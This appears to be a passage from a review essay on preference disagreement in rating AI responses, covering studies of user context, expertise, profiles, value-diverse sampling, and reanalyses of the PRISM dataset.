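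### Predicting choices from context

If the context view is right, a model should predict people's choices much better when it is given their circumstances. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, draw on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgements, which are supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which are not. They argue that many comparisons of AI responses, perhaps most, call for non-basic judgements, which a change in circumstances could reverse.

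To test whether models could follow such reversals, they had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses, along with contexts that favour one or the other. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class needs the response with facts about vitamins and the history of the topping, while a student entering a business competition needs the one about profits. Without the context, a model can pick the right response no more than 50% of the time. The researchers' own reward model, trained on similar examples, was right 98.5% of the time when given a short statement of what mattered and 96.2% when given a description of the user's situation.

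These examples show that context can decide which response is better, but the researchers designed them to do so. Real votes are a fairer test of how often it does. For 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 made up a plausible context based on the prompt and the two responses. Adding these contexts improved the accuracy of nine models by about 1 to 8 percentage points. When GPT-4 was also given the voter's choice, the gain was 7 to 14 points.

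The first gain may understate the value of context, because GPT-4 could only guess at the voters' circumstances. But the second is inflated, because a context written by someone who knows the answer can give it away. If the voter chose the shorter response, GPT-4 could simply write that the user wants something brief. Pitis and colleagues describe the extreme case in their theoretical analysis, which divides the error in a predicted preference into two parts:

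total error ≤ error given the true context + error from guessing the wrong context

A context that reads "The preferred response is B" reduces the first part to zero, but it explains nothing because the context is as hard to guess as the answer was. Contexts that apply to many choices are more informative, but the results for them were weaker. When one invented user profile was used for every prompt, the same reward model averaged 80% accuracy, and it was predicting choices made by GPT-4 Turbo playing the user.

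### Whether beginners want simpler answers

The headphones example assumed that beginners prefer simple explanations and experts prefer technical ones. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) found only the expert half of that pattern in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. A language model rated the expertise of each user and of the assistant's responses, and estimated the user's satisfaction. It classed 64% of users as novices. Yet the assistant responded at one of the two highest levels in 77% of conversations, and novices were generally satisfied with these responses. Satisfaction fell when the assistant's level was below the user's, mainly on complex tasks.

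If beginners like expert answers too, differences in expertise will cause less disagreement than the example suggests. But the evidence is only correlational. Responses that sound more expert may also be more accurate or complete, and no participant compared a simple answer with a technical one of equal quality.

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) reports an experiment closer to this comparison. Forty students used a chatbot for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. For each of 1,270 questions, they rated their own expertise and then scored two responses, one written for that level and one written without that information. The average score was 4.36 out of 5 for the matched responses and 3.71 for the others.

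In a follow-up with 16 of the students and a newer model, matching responses to their level raised scores from 3.60 to 4.08 on questions where they were novices and from 3.52 to 4.28 where they were experts. It made almost no difference where they were intermediate (3.66 and 3.67), which would make sense if the default response already suits that level. However, nobody scored a response written for the wrong level, so some of the gain may have come from the extra instructions about how to write.

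The students' expertise also changed from question to question, and sometimes within a session as they learned more or met unfamiliar ideas. A student can be an expert on chemical bonds and a novice on spectroscopy. That student would prefer technical answers on some days and simple ones on others, and a record of those choices could easily look like noise.

An assistant can't always tell from someone's wording how expert they are, either. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking tests with an AI assistant, novices wrote longer queries than experts and used more jargon. An assistant that took the jargon as a sign of expertise would have given novices terse, technical answers.

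### What a profile adds to a conversation

Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, tested whether assistants write better responses when given a profile of the user. They drew 1,000 requests from 71,221 sessions in which users of a Chinese AI assistant had given negative feedback. The requests cover 12 kinds of task, from office writing to health. Each comes with a profile listing the user's age group, region, schooling, stage of life, phone price, how much they use AI, and how often they like or dislike responses. Seven assistants answered every request with and without the profile, and a reward model, also given the profile, compared the two responses. In a separate test on 800 pairs, this reward model matched users' choices 82% of the time, about as often as human annotators did.

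When the request opened the conversation, the reward model scored the response written with the profile higher 50.2% of the time. When the request came after earlier turns, the figure was 41.2% overall, falling from 42.7% after one turn to 39.6% after four or more. Hong and colleagues suggest that the profile and the conversation contain some of the same information. This fits the context view, since each turn reveals more of what the user needs and leaves less for a profile to add.

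Overlap can't fully explain the result, though. If the profiles were only redundant, responses written with them should win 50% of the time, but these profiles made responses worse. One reason may be that most assistants wrote shorter responses when they had a profile, and those that shortened them most lost most often. GPT-5.5, the only assistant that didn't consistently shorten its responses, was also the only one to benefit from profiles in all five groups of users, who were grouped by their feedback habits.

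Hong and colleagues sorted the 800 test pairs by the reason one response was better, with 200 pairs for each of four reasons. When the reason was style, adding the user's profile improved the accuracy of all 19 models they tested as judges, by an average of 10.7 percentage points. When the reason was a better inference about the user's underlying need, the profile lowered accuracy by an average of 1.9 points. Human annotators, who saw no profiles, identified the user's choice in 80% of those pairs. Apparently, the conversation and the responses contained most of the information about needs, and the user's age and schooling added little.

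This is weak evidence against the context view, because the profiles lacked the facts that matter most to it, such as what the user was trying to do. The benchmark also can't compare needs with values, since the researchers screened the sessions for politically sensitive content.

Profiles built from past conversations can also mistake a passing need for a permanent trait. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), people checked facts that a language model had inferred about users from their chats. Among 1,225 facts they marked as uncertain, 54% drew too broad a conclusion from narrow evidence, such as a claim that someone "is learning French" after one translation request. When models used such profiles to personalise responses, human judges found the results no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases. *CUPID* (2025), a benchmark of 756 interaction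 histories, is based on the premise that one person's preferences change with the situation. The ten models tested on it struggled to identify which earlier situations were relevant to a new request.

### Tastes and values presented as context

Some of what researchers supply as context describes users' tastes or values rather than their circumstances. Malaviya and colleagues' list of contextual attributes includes expertise and location, but also length, format, tone and political views. A judge who is told that the user wants a short summary has learned about a taste, so any resulting agreement between judges isn't evidence that people differ mainly in their needs.

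The wording of the judges' task makes this problem worse. People who know a user's politics may agree on which response would suit that user even if they disagree about politics themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben both read that the user who asked for ways to physically discipline a pet sees nothing wrong with hitting animals. They may agree that the list of methods fits the request better than the refusal, even though Ana thinks the assistant should have refused. A stricter test would give judges only facts, such as the size of the dog and what it had done, and ask which response they themselves would prefer in that situation. None of the experiments above did this.

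Sometimes a value can safely be treated as context. If someone who keeps kosher asks for a dinner recipe, an assistant can leave out pork without taking a position on Jewish law, and people who eat pork lose nothing. But if a Catholic and an atheist each ask whether abortion is wrong, tailoring the answer to each person means giving them different answers to a contested moral question. An experiment that counted religion as context and measured how much it improved predictions would not distinguish these two cases.

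Lasting circumstances are also hard to tell apart from taste. A nurse who reads answers on her phone between patients may choose the shorter response fifty times in a row. A personalised model would predict that she prefers short answers, and would be right until she moved to a desk job and wanted more detail. The style results from *UXBench Pro* may partly reflect cases like hers, since facts about people's lives helped to predict which presentation they preferred. Separating taste from circumstances requires observing the same person in different situations. In PRISM, people's ratings change with the type of conversation, but some differences between people persist on matched prompts. Even those differences could come from a job, a disability or a level of schooling that stayed the same throughout the study.

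## The case that contested values matter and most datasets hide them

Most of the evidence for the style and context views comes from responses that models generated in the usual way. On the values view, these responses are too similar to show how often people would disagree over values.

### A survey of 15,000 people

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested how far people differ by offering them responses written to express different values. They used the polling company YouGov to survey nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, write four responses to each: its default answer, two that expressed opposite values, and one that struck a balance between them. Each person chose a favourite response to each of 20 prompts.

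For 70% of the prompts, the opposing values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which give more weight to reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, diversity and a say in decisions. In the example about talking to a mother, the traditional response says she "deserves your obedience and gratitude", while the secular-rational one treats the conversation as a problem to solve step by step.

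The researchers chose the dimensions based on an earlier study with about 200 people per country, in which they tried four dimensions and also asked people to write the responses they would have liked to get. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions divided people most clearly.

The main survey scored each choice 0 if the response was traditional, 0.5 if it was balanced and 1 if it was secular-rational. It used the same scale for survival (0) to self-expression (1). Each person's position on a dimension was their average score. In all five countries, positions clustered around the balanced midpoint, but substantial numbers of people fell on either side of it on both dimensions. The countries looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were about everyday matters, whereas the World Values Survey covers subjects such as God and abortion.

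The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both dimensions, so the models seem to leave out the values of more than half the population.

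That comparison probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models do. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or 7 on each if the two were equally common. The main analysis leaves out choices of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so an American's position on each dimension rests on about three choices. If people had picked at random among the other three responses, their average scores after three choices would centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.24, and they would be scattered on both sides of both dimensions, much as the real raters were. About 40% would score 0.5 or more on both, close to the 41% in the survey, though the models' lowest scores need not have been exactly 0.5.

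Chance affects a model's score much less than a person's, because the model's score averages over every prompt on a dimension. The models' scores therefore cluster more tightly than people's partly because each is based on more answers. It would help to separate lasting values from noise if we checked whether people who chose traditional responses on half of their prompts also did so on the other half. But chance can't explain why the models all lean the same way, and that lean matters most for preference datasets.

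### Why a model's responses share the same values

Developers usually produce several candidate responses by running a language model repeatedly on the same prompt. The model picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a list of options with different probabilities, so the wording changes from run to run. But every run starts from the same probabilities, so the most probable kind of answer tends to come up every time. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of its responses began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

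Suppose a model gives a traditional response to a certain prompt 4% of the time. The chance that four separate runs produce at least one is:

1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.15

The share of four-response sets that included a traditional response also averaged 15% across the study's everyday prompts. For survival values, the share was 30%. Drawing the four responses from different models doesn't help much if all the models favor the same values. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, doesn't help much either, because a model can phrase the same values in many ways.

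This similarity limits what anyone can learn from raters' choices. Let c be the value content of a response, for example how traditional it is, and let v be the weight a particular rater gives to that content. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v × (cA − cB) + s)))

The term s stands for every other difference between the two responses. If both are equally traditional, cA − cB is zero and v disappears from the formula, so every value of v fits the rater's choices equally well. No method that learns only from such choices can recover v, however many comparisons it has.

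In practice, two responses usually differ only slightly. The information a choice gives about v grows roughly with the square of that difference, so if the difference is halved, researchers need about four times as many choices to estimate v with the same precision.

### Getting responses that differ

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask a model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single output. The model writes each response with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, though the instruction mentions neither. The models could evidently already write such responses but rarely did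 so by default.

To find out whether this makes values easier to learn, the researchers used prompts from PRISM, whose raters had often been encouraged to talk about values or controversial subjects. They compared three sets of candidate responses to these prompts: independent responses from one model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated responses from one model. A GPT-4o judge simulated a rater who always wanted a particular value by picking the response closest to it. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices and had the same judge compare the trained models' responses with those of the original models. A win rate of 50% means the trained model learned nothing about the value.

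These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model:

| Value to learn | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, negatively correlated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
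| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

The researchers tested four training methods on two model sizes for each of the four values, a total of 32 combinations. Negatively correlated responses gave the best result in 31 of them. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values with examples in its prompt.

This is strong evidence that a standard dataset can hide a preference over values even when the rater applies it to every choice. But the rater was a model instructed to judge by one criterion. The experiment doesn't measure how many people have such preferences or how strongly they hold them.

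### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first round of each conversation, raters chose among a default response and three negatively correlated ones, and in later rounds all four were negatively correlated. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

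Two features make the dataset useful for studying disagreement. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see directly where raters disagree, which PRISM doesn't allow. The typical rater also completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which gives more data for estimating the personal weights that Barreto and colleagues propose.

The researchers had a model write prompts so that many people could judge the same responses, and they told it to avoid politics, human rights, hate speech and health. Raters could raise politics or religion in their own prompts, but those are less useful for comparing raters. The part of the dataset best suited to measuring disagreement therefore leaves out some of the subjects on which values divide people most.

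The raters aren't representative of their countries in every way, either. They all had to know some English, even those who judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't match the raters' education to that of the population.

### Preferences made from survey answers

Another way to get responses that differ in values is to start from values people have already stated. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, and dropped 18 others, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services. They then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching the population by sex, age and education.

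The researchers gave a language model each person's answers to each group of questions, along with their demographic details. The model generated a situation in which that person might ask an assistant for advice, then wrote one response in line with the answers and another against them. A model then expanded both into fuller replies. Each resulting preference triplet contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and the researchers report about 500,000 triplets in total. In one, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred response advises against it. The researchers didn't filter out objectionable views, so if someone said in the survey that bribery is justifiable, the preferred responses defend it.

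To test whether a model could learn from the triplets, Agarwal and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They compared the models' answers to practical dilemmas with each country's scores in GLOBE, a separate study of the values of 17,300 middle managers. Training narrowed the gap between each model and its country by 16% (Japan) to 28% (India), but the five models differed from one another only 18% as much as the countries did. Value differences can therefore get lost in training even when the data contain them.

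The researchers also recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan to compare pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote each one. Evaluators preferred the PLURAL model to the original Llama 66% of the time overall, with rates of 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. The result in Brazil was not significantly different from chance. Evaluators preferred the PLURAL model to a model trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% of the time in Brazil.

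However, the evaluators were judging which response was more typical of values commonly held in their country, not which they preferred. They also said which response better matched their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues report only the judgements about the country. The two judgements can differ. For example, one evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony and unity, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The researchers also chose 36 prompts on which the two models' scores differed most, so evaluators would have found the difference harder to spot on ordinary prompts.

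The PLURAL triplets are evidence that developers can teach values to a model, but not of how often users disagree over values, because no user chose any of the responses. A language model inferred each preference from a survey answer, and that inference may be wrong. Someone who tells an interviewer that children should be obedient may still want an even-handed answer from an assistant. One reason for caution is that, in the 15,000-person survey, dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey hardly separated them when people chose between responses to everyday prompts.

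### Whether the responses differ only in values

If responses that differ in values also differ in tone, length or usefulness, a choice between them may have nothing to do with values. Length was probably not a serious problem in the 15,000-person survey, because the researchers asked for two or three sentences each time. Tone and usefulness varied much more than length.

In one prompt, a user asks for keyboard shortcuts to speed up their work. The survival response (54 words) lists three shortcuts and an instruction to get on with the job. The self-expression response (47 words) contains a question about what kind of workflow the user would like, but no shortcuts. A rater could easily prefer the first because it answers the question. In another prompt, a user asks how to change a flat tyre, and the self-expression response includes the suggestion that the task can be "a meditative process",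 which is little help to someone stuck by the road.

Other contrasts could reflect people's circumstances. For a user redecorating a living room, the survival response recommends durable furniture and easy-to-clean surfaces. That would suit a parent of small children whatever their values.

Some of the contrasts do concern contested values. On how mitochondria became part of human cells, the traditional response refers to "the divine hand", while the secular-rational one describes how early cells engulfed bacteria. But the secular-rational response also explains the biology much better, so a devout biologist might choose it. The survey's scores don't distinguish these cases from the one about keyboard shortcuts.

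People chose Llama's default answer over the value-laden responses 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. The main analysis excludes these choices, so it shows which values people favour when they pick another response, but not how often they want an answer that expresses particular values. The default answers themselves usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values. Including the default choices shifted people's scores towards self-expression, though a sizeable group in every country still leaned towards survival. Some people may have chosen the default for its values and others because it was plain and useful.

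In the Community Alignment dataset, a preference about length could also be mistaken for a preference about values. The researchers told the model to keep the default response short but gave no such instruction for the other three. A rater who likes brief answers might therefore keep choosing the default and appear to favour its values.

One pair of responses in the PLURAL evaluation allows a cleaner comparison. It concerns someone who would have to compete with coworkers for a senior job. Both responses are direct, in the first person and under 100 words, but the speaker in one would apply for the job, while the speaker in the other would not, for the sake of workplace relationships. Raters who disagreed over this pair would probably be disagreeing about the advice, though they might still have different circumstances in mind, such as how badly the person needs the money.

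### How often ordinary users raise contested values

When researchers write responses to differ in values, they deliberately increase the share of disagreement that is due to values. How much this matters outside their studies depends on how often ordinary prompts can be answered in ways that differ in values.

Political conversations are the easiest to count. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. WildChat recorded people who used ChatGPT free of charge and agreed to share their data. LMSYS-Chat comes from Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration site. ShareChat consists of conversations that users chose to make public. Multiplying the share of conversations that were political by the share of those in which the user took a position gives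 the last column:

| Collection | Political conversations | Political conversations in which the user takes a position | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3.3% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.4% |
| ShareChat | 18.7% | 27.8% | 5.2% |

ShareChat's figures are much higher, probably because people like to share conversations that reveal something about themselves. The other two collections are probably closer to private use, though none of the three is a representative sample.

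Zu defines politics broadly enough to include help with a government form, and human coders disagreed with about 23% of the main classifier's "political" labels. Across the three collections, 65% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, and only 9% expressed an opinion or made an argument. But users' values can affect which response they prefer even when they don't state a view. For example, two people who ask what a new immigration law does may want different things emphasised. The share of WildChat conversations in which political values could divide users is therefore probably between 0.3% and 3.3%.

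Political conversations are also more common in longer exchanges and in some regions. In WildChat, they made up 2.6% of exchanges with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. The share was 2.3% in North America and 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. A dataset of single prompts from American users would miss many of these conversations.

Contested values come up outside politics too. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) draws on WildChat for questions about guilt, forgiveness, family conflict and obligation, in which religion may be relevant even though the user doesn't mention it. Someone who asks whether to forgive a parent could get quite different advice from a priest and a secular therapist. The total must be higher than the figure for politics because such questions occur, but we can't infer from this how common they are.

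In the earlier hypothetical example, values accounted for 4% of disagreement when the responses differed mainly in style, and 64% when they differed mainly in content. If 4% of prompts produced responses that differed mainly in content and the rest produced responses that differed mainly in style, values would account for about 6% of all disagreement. If researchers raised the share of prompts that produced content differences to half, values would account for 34%.

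A small share of use can still be a very large number of conversations. ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to OpenAI figures that Zu cites. If 1% of those raised a question on which users' values conflict, that would be 180 million messages a week.

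## What PRISM and its follow-up studies found

Ordinary users rarely raise contested values, so researchers studying disagreement over them have to ask people to bring them up. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues did this for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in November and December 2023. They surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything they liked ("unguided"), two about something that reflected their values, and two about something on which people in their community or country would disagree. In each one, they wrote the opening prompt, scored responses from up to four randomly chosen models, and continued with the highest-scoring one. The instructions strongly affected which topics people chose. Of the 158 conversations about abortion, 142 came from people who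 had been told to pick a controversial subject, while 317 of the 360 about recipes and cooking were unguided.

PRISM therefore has far more material on contested values than the Arena votes or HelpSteer2. But because almost every response has only one rater, researchers have to use people's scores across many conversations to infer how their preferences differ. Two later studies tried to do this, one by reanalysing the original scores and the other by inviting some of the same people back.

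### How rankings change with topic and region

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often their responses beat the others', using only people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model that came fourth overall, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations. Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Differences between people can't explain this, since the same people contributed to the rankings for all three types of conversation. Either they wanted something different when the subject changed, or the models handled some subjects better than others.

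The shift only partly supports the context view. One participant asked whether a trans woman should be allowed to compete professionally against other women. Two Claude models gave the same reply, that they had no definitive view and that there were reasonable arguments on several sides, and the participant scored it 5 and 6 out of 100. The participant may have needed arguments for an essay, or may have thought the answer was obvious and that an assistant ought to say so. In either case, a model that often replies this way will drop in the rankings for controversial subjects.

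Rankings also varied by region. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, Llama 2 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. These shifts could reflect cultural values, but the regional groups were small, with roughly 60 people in Asia and 115 in Africa, judging by the paper's counts of conversations by topic. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the results were so noisy that the top ten models came out fairly even, so a model could move several places by chance. People in different regions also asked about different things. For example, US participants raised abortion more often than people from almost any other region.

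It is clearer that no single model suited most people. In the US sample, the most popular model gave the top-scoring response in 45% of the conversations it appeared in. That is well above the 25% expected by chance with four responses, but people preferred one of three randomly chosen alternatives more than half the time.

### Different scores for identical responses

Kirk and colleagues searched the 8,011 opening prompts for groups in which both the prompts and the responses were nearly the same. They found 124 groups, and the highest and lowest scores in a group differed by 36 points on average. In 40 cases, two or more people had scored exactly the same response to the same prompt, and the average gap was 35 points. For example, fourteen people, half of them religious, asked "Does God exist?" in almost exactly those words. When one model answered with the single word "yes", one person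 scored that response 71 and two others scored it 17.

These scores don't establish that the first person was a believer and the other two were not. Similar gaps appear where religion and politics have no bearing. Eight people who typed "hello" received the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. A believer could also have given "yes" a low score because one word is a poor answer to such a question.

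People can score responses differently and still have the same preferences. If Ana scores every response 35 points lower than Ben, they still agree about which one is best. These gaps in scores show that people reacted differently to the same text, but part of the difference comes from how generously they used the slider.

Kirk and colleagues also found 44 cases in which one person scored identical responses more than once. The average gap between those scores was 5.8 points, and the median was 1. In nearly all of these cases the identical responses were on the screen together, usually because two related models had produced the same text. The small gap shows that people can put a slider in nearly the same place twice in a row, but not that they would give the same score a week later, so it doesn't establish that noise is a small part of the 35-point gap between people.

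### How much people want a model to share their values

Before the conversations, participants rated how important various attributes were in an AI model, on a scale from 0 to 100. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations between 14 and 16. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values or cultural perspectives. The average was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which would put about one person in six below 28 and another one in six above 80.

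People disagree about whether an assistant should adapt to their values at all, as well as about which values it should express. In their comments, one participant wanted a model to "reflect Western cultural norms", another wanted it to be sensitive to indigenous views, and others wanted it to stay neutral or to challenge their opinions. An assistant that adopted each user's politics would please some of these people and annoy others with the same political views.

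The question is limited evidence for the values view because it measures only how much people say they want their values reflected. It doesn't measure what those values are or how they affect the choice between two responses. Someone who gives a low score may still dislike a response that contradicts their religion.

### What formatting and refusals explain

Kirk and colleagues then tested how well visible features of the responses explained their scores. Longer responses, numbered lists and a question at the end raised scores. Line breaks and reminders that the speaker was an AI without personal opinions lowered them, and outright refusals lowered them more than those reminders did. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variance in scores.

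This seems to count against the style view, but the other 94% isn't evidence for values. It includes the effects of how accurate and relevant each response was, how generously each person used the slider, and noise. Like the Arena's style adjustment, the regression also gave each feature the same weight for everyone, so it would miss opposite tastes that cancel out.

The study's design also reduced the role of style. The researchers told every model to stay within 50 words, to keep length from dominating people's judgements. The median response was still 57 words, but the instruction ruled out contrasts as large as the one between the two necklace responses. If the limit halved the typical difference in length, it cut the disagreement due to length to a quarter, because that disagreement grows with the square of the difference.

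### Length still mattered most

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these scores, all from the opening turn. They compared responses only with others in the same conversation:

score = baseline for the conversation + (weights × features) + model + position on screen + error

The baseline accounts for anything that affects all the responses in a conversation equally, such as a generous rater or a difficult prompt. The term for the model accounts for its general popularity. This leaves the effect of twelve features that the researchers calculated from the text.

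Length was the strongest of the twelve factors. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, even though the 50-word limit had narrowed the differences in length. Relevance to the prompt came next, at 3.69 points.

The researchers also estimated how much each weight varied between people, and how much it varied between one person's conversations. The last two columns of this table give the standard deviation of the weight on a common scale, on which the average weight for length is 0.23:

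| Feature | Average effect in points | Variation between people | Variation between one person's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Coherence | +1.58 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Some people like lists and headings more than others do, and their liking hardly changes from one conversation to the next. People don't differ in how much they value relevance overall, but it matters more in some conversations than in others. Length falls in between, because the weight one person gives it varies as much between conversations as the average weight varies between people.

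If the weights follow a bell curve, about 10% of people prefer shorter responses on the whole. Fradkin and colleagues' estimate for Arena voters, a quite different group of users, was almost the same at 9%. People are more divided over refusals and disclaimers, which about 27% would reward. Some of them may like a modest tone and others may believe that a machine shouldn't give opinions on moral questions, but the estimate can't distinguish between these reasons.

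The variation between conversations is good evidence that a person's preferences aren't fixed, but not all of it comes from the user's changing needs. It could include a passing mood, or an unmeasured quality that happened to go with length in one set of four responses. Part of the variation does depend on the request. The bonus for length was 1.38 points larger when a prompt was one standard deviation longer, and 1.68 points larger on controversial subjects than in unguided conversations. People who usually write long prompts might therefore seem to have a lasting taste for long answers, but when Chen and colleagues allowed for this, the variation between people in the weight they gave to length fell only from 0.171 to 0.165.

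This analysis leaves most of the variation in people's scores unexplained. The twelve features, the model and the response's position on screen together explain 26% of the variance within conversations, and the model and position alone explain 20%. Which model wrote the response therefore matters more than the twelve measured features, perhaps because models differ in accuracy, humour or the opinions they express.

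### Do people reward what they say they want?

Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the priorities people stated in the survey, such as factual accuracy or creativity, and the reasons they later gave for their choices, possibly because people don't know what they like. Chen and colleagues suspected that the choice of measure also mattered, and tested seven stated priorities against three measures of the same attributes.

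The first measure was a single feature of the text, such as the number of figures and capitalised words per hundred words for "factual and informative". The second combined all twelve features, weighted by how well they predicted other people's opinions of a response. The third was other participants' average opinion of the model that wrote the response, regardless of the text, so a response counted as factual if people had generally found that model factual.

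| Measure of the attribute | Average match for all seven priorities | Match for "reflects my values" |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Twelve features combined | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Other people's opinion of the model | 0.85 | 0.17 |

A match of 0.85 means that a response one standard deviation stronger on an attribute gains an extra 0.85 points from someone who rates that attribute one standard deviation higher among their priorities. This is small beside the 5.56 points for length, but clearly above zero. When the researchers paired each priority with opinions about a different attribute, the average match fell to −0.06, so people weren't just rewarding models that everyone thought were good.

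The third measure shows that stated priorities are related to behaviour, although the first measure alone would suggest they are not. It also shows that figures and capital letters are a poor guide to what people mean by "factual". People tended to see longer responses as more factual, so a preference for length in the data may be partly a preference for information and not only for style.

The results for values, in the last column, are too imprecise to distinguish from zero with any of the measures. This is unsurprising for the third measure. People can agree on which models are fluent, so other people's opinions help to predict which model Ana will find fluent. But if Ana and Ben have opposite values, a model that reflects Ben's values won't reflect hers. Averaging everyone's opinions about whether a model "reflects my values" therefore mixes answers to different questions, and the average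 is a poor guide to any one person's opinion.

People's specific requests predicted how much they liked longer responses, but their more abstract priorities, the relative importance they gave to the seven attributes, did not. Participants wrote comments after each conversation, and Chen and colleagues searched these for requests for shorter or longer responses. People who had asked for shorter responses more often in other conversations gave a smaller scoring bonus for length. A one-standard-deviation difference in these requests lowered the bonus by 0.78 points. The result held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Their search missed most of the requests that people had phrased indirectly.

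### How much personal information improves predictions

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two responses a person would score higher in a conversation that the model had not been trained on. A pooled model was right for 65.8% of pairs. The researchers then added different kinds of personal information:

| Change to the model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Comments about length and formatting from other conversations | +0.13 |
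| Which AI models the person liked in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Stated priorities, with other people's opinions of the models | +0.02 |
| The person's own feature weights, from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Similarity of the response to the person's self-description | −0.03 |
| Stated priorities, with the features of the text | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| A better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

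Out of 10,000 pairs, the original model would predict 6,580 correctly. Adding the most useful personal information would increase that by 13, while using a better pooled model would increase it by 111. Adding demographics made the predictions worse. A model with many extra variables can fit chance patterns in its training data, which make its predictions about new people less accurate.

This is compatible with the finding that people have different tastes in length, lists and refusals. PRISM contains about 21 opening-turn scores per person, from a median of six conversations. When the researchers randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.02. They then simulated people whose tastes differed by as much as their main analysis suggested, and the correlation for length was still only 0.04. So we can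 be fairly confident that tastes differ across the population, but we still know little about any particular person's tastes.

The small gains are therefore a reason for caution about personalising from a few conversations, but they don't prove that people want the same thing. We also don't know how close 65.8% is to the best possible result. Some of the remaining errors must be due to noise, but participants rescored too few responses for us to estimate how much.

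### Why the measure of values is too weak

Only one of the twelve features was meant to capture whether a response fitted the rater's values. In the survey, people had described their beliefs and guiding principles in two to five sentences. Chen and colleagues used a small language model to convert each response and self-description into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the lists were. On average, a response one standard deviation more similar to the rater's self-description scored only 0.83 points higher. As the table above shows, this similarity did not improve predictions.

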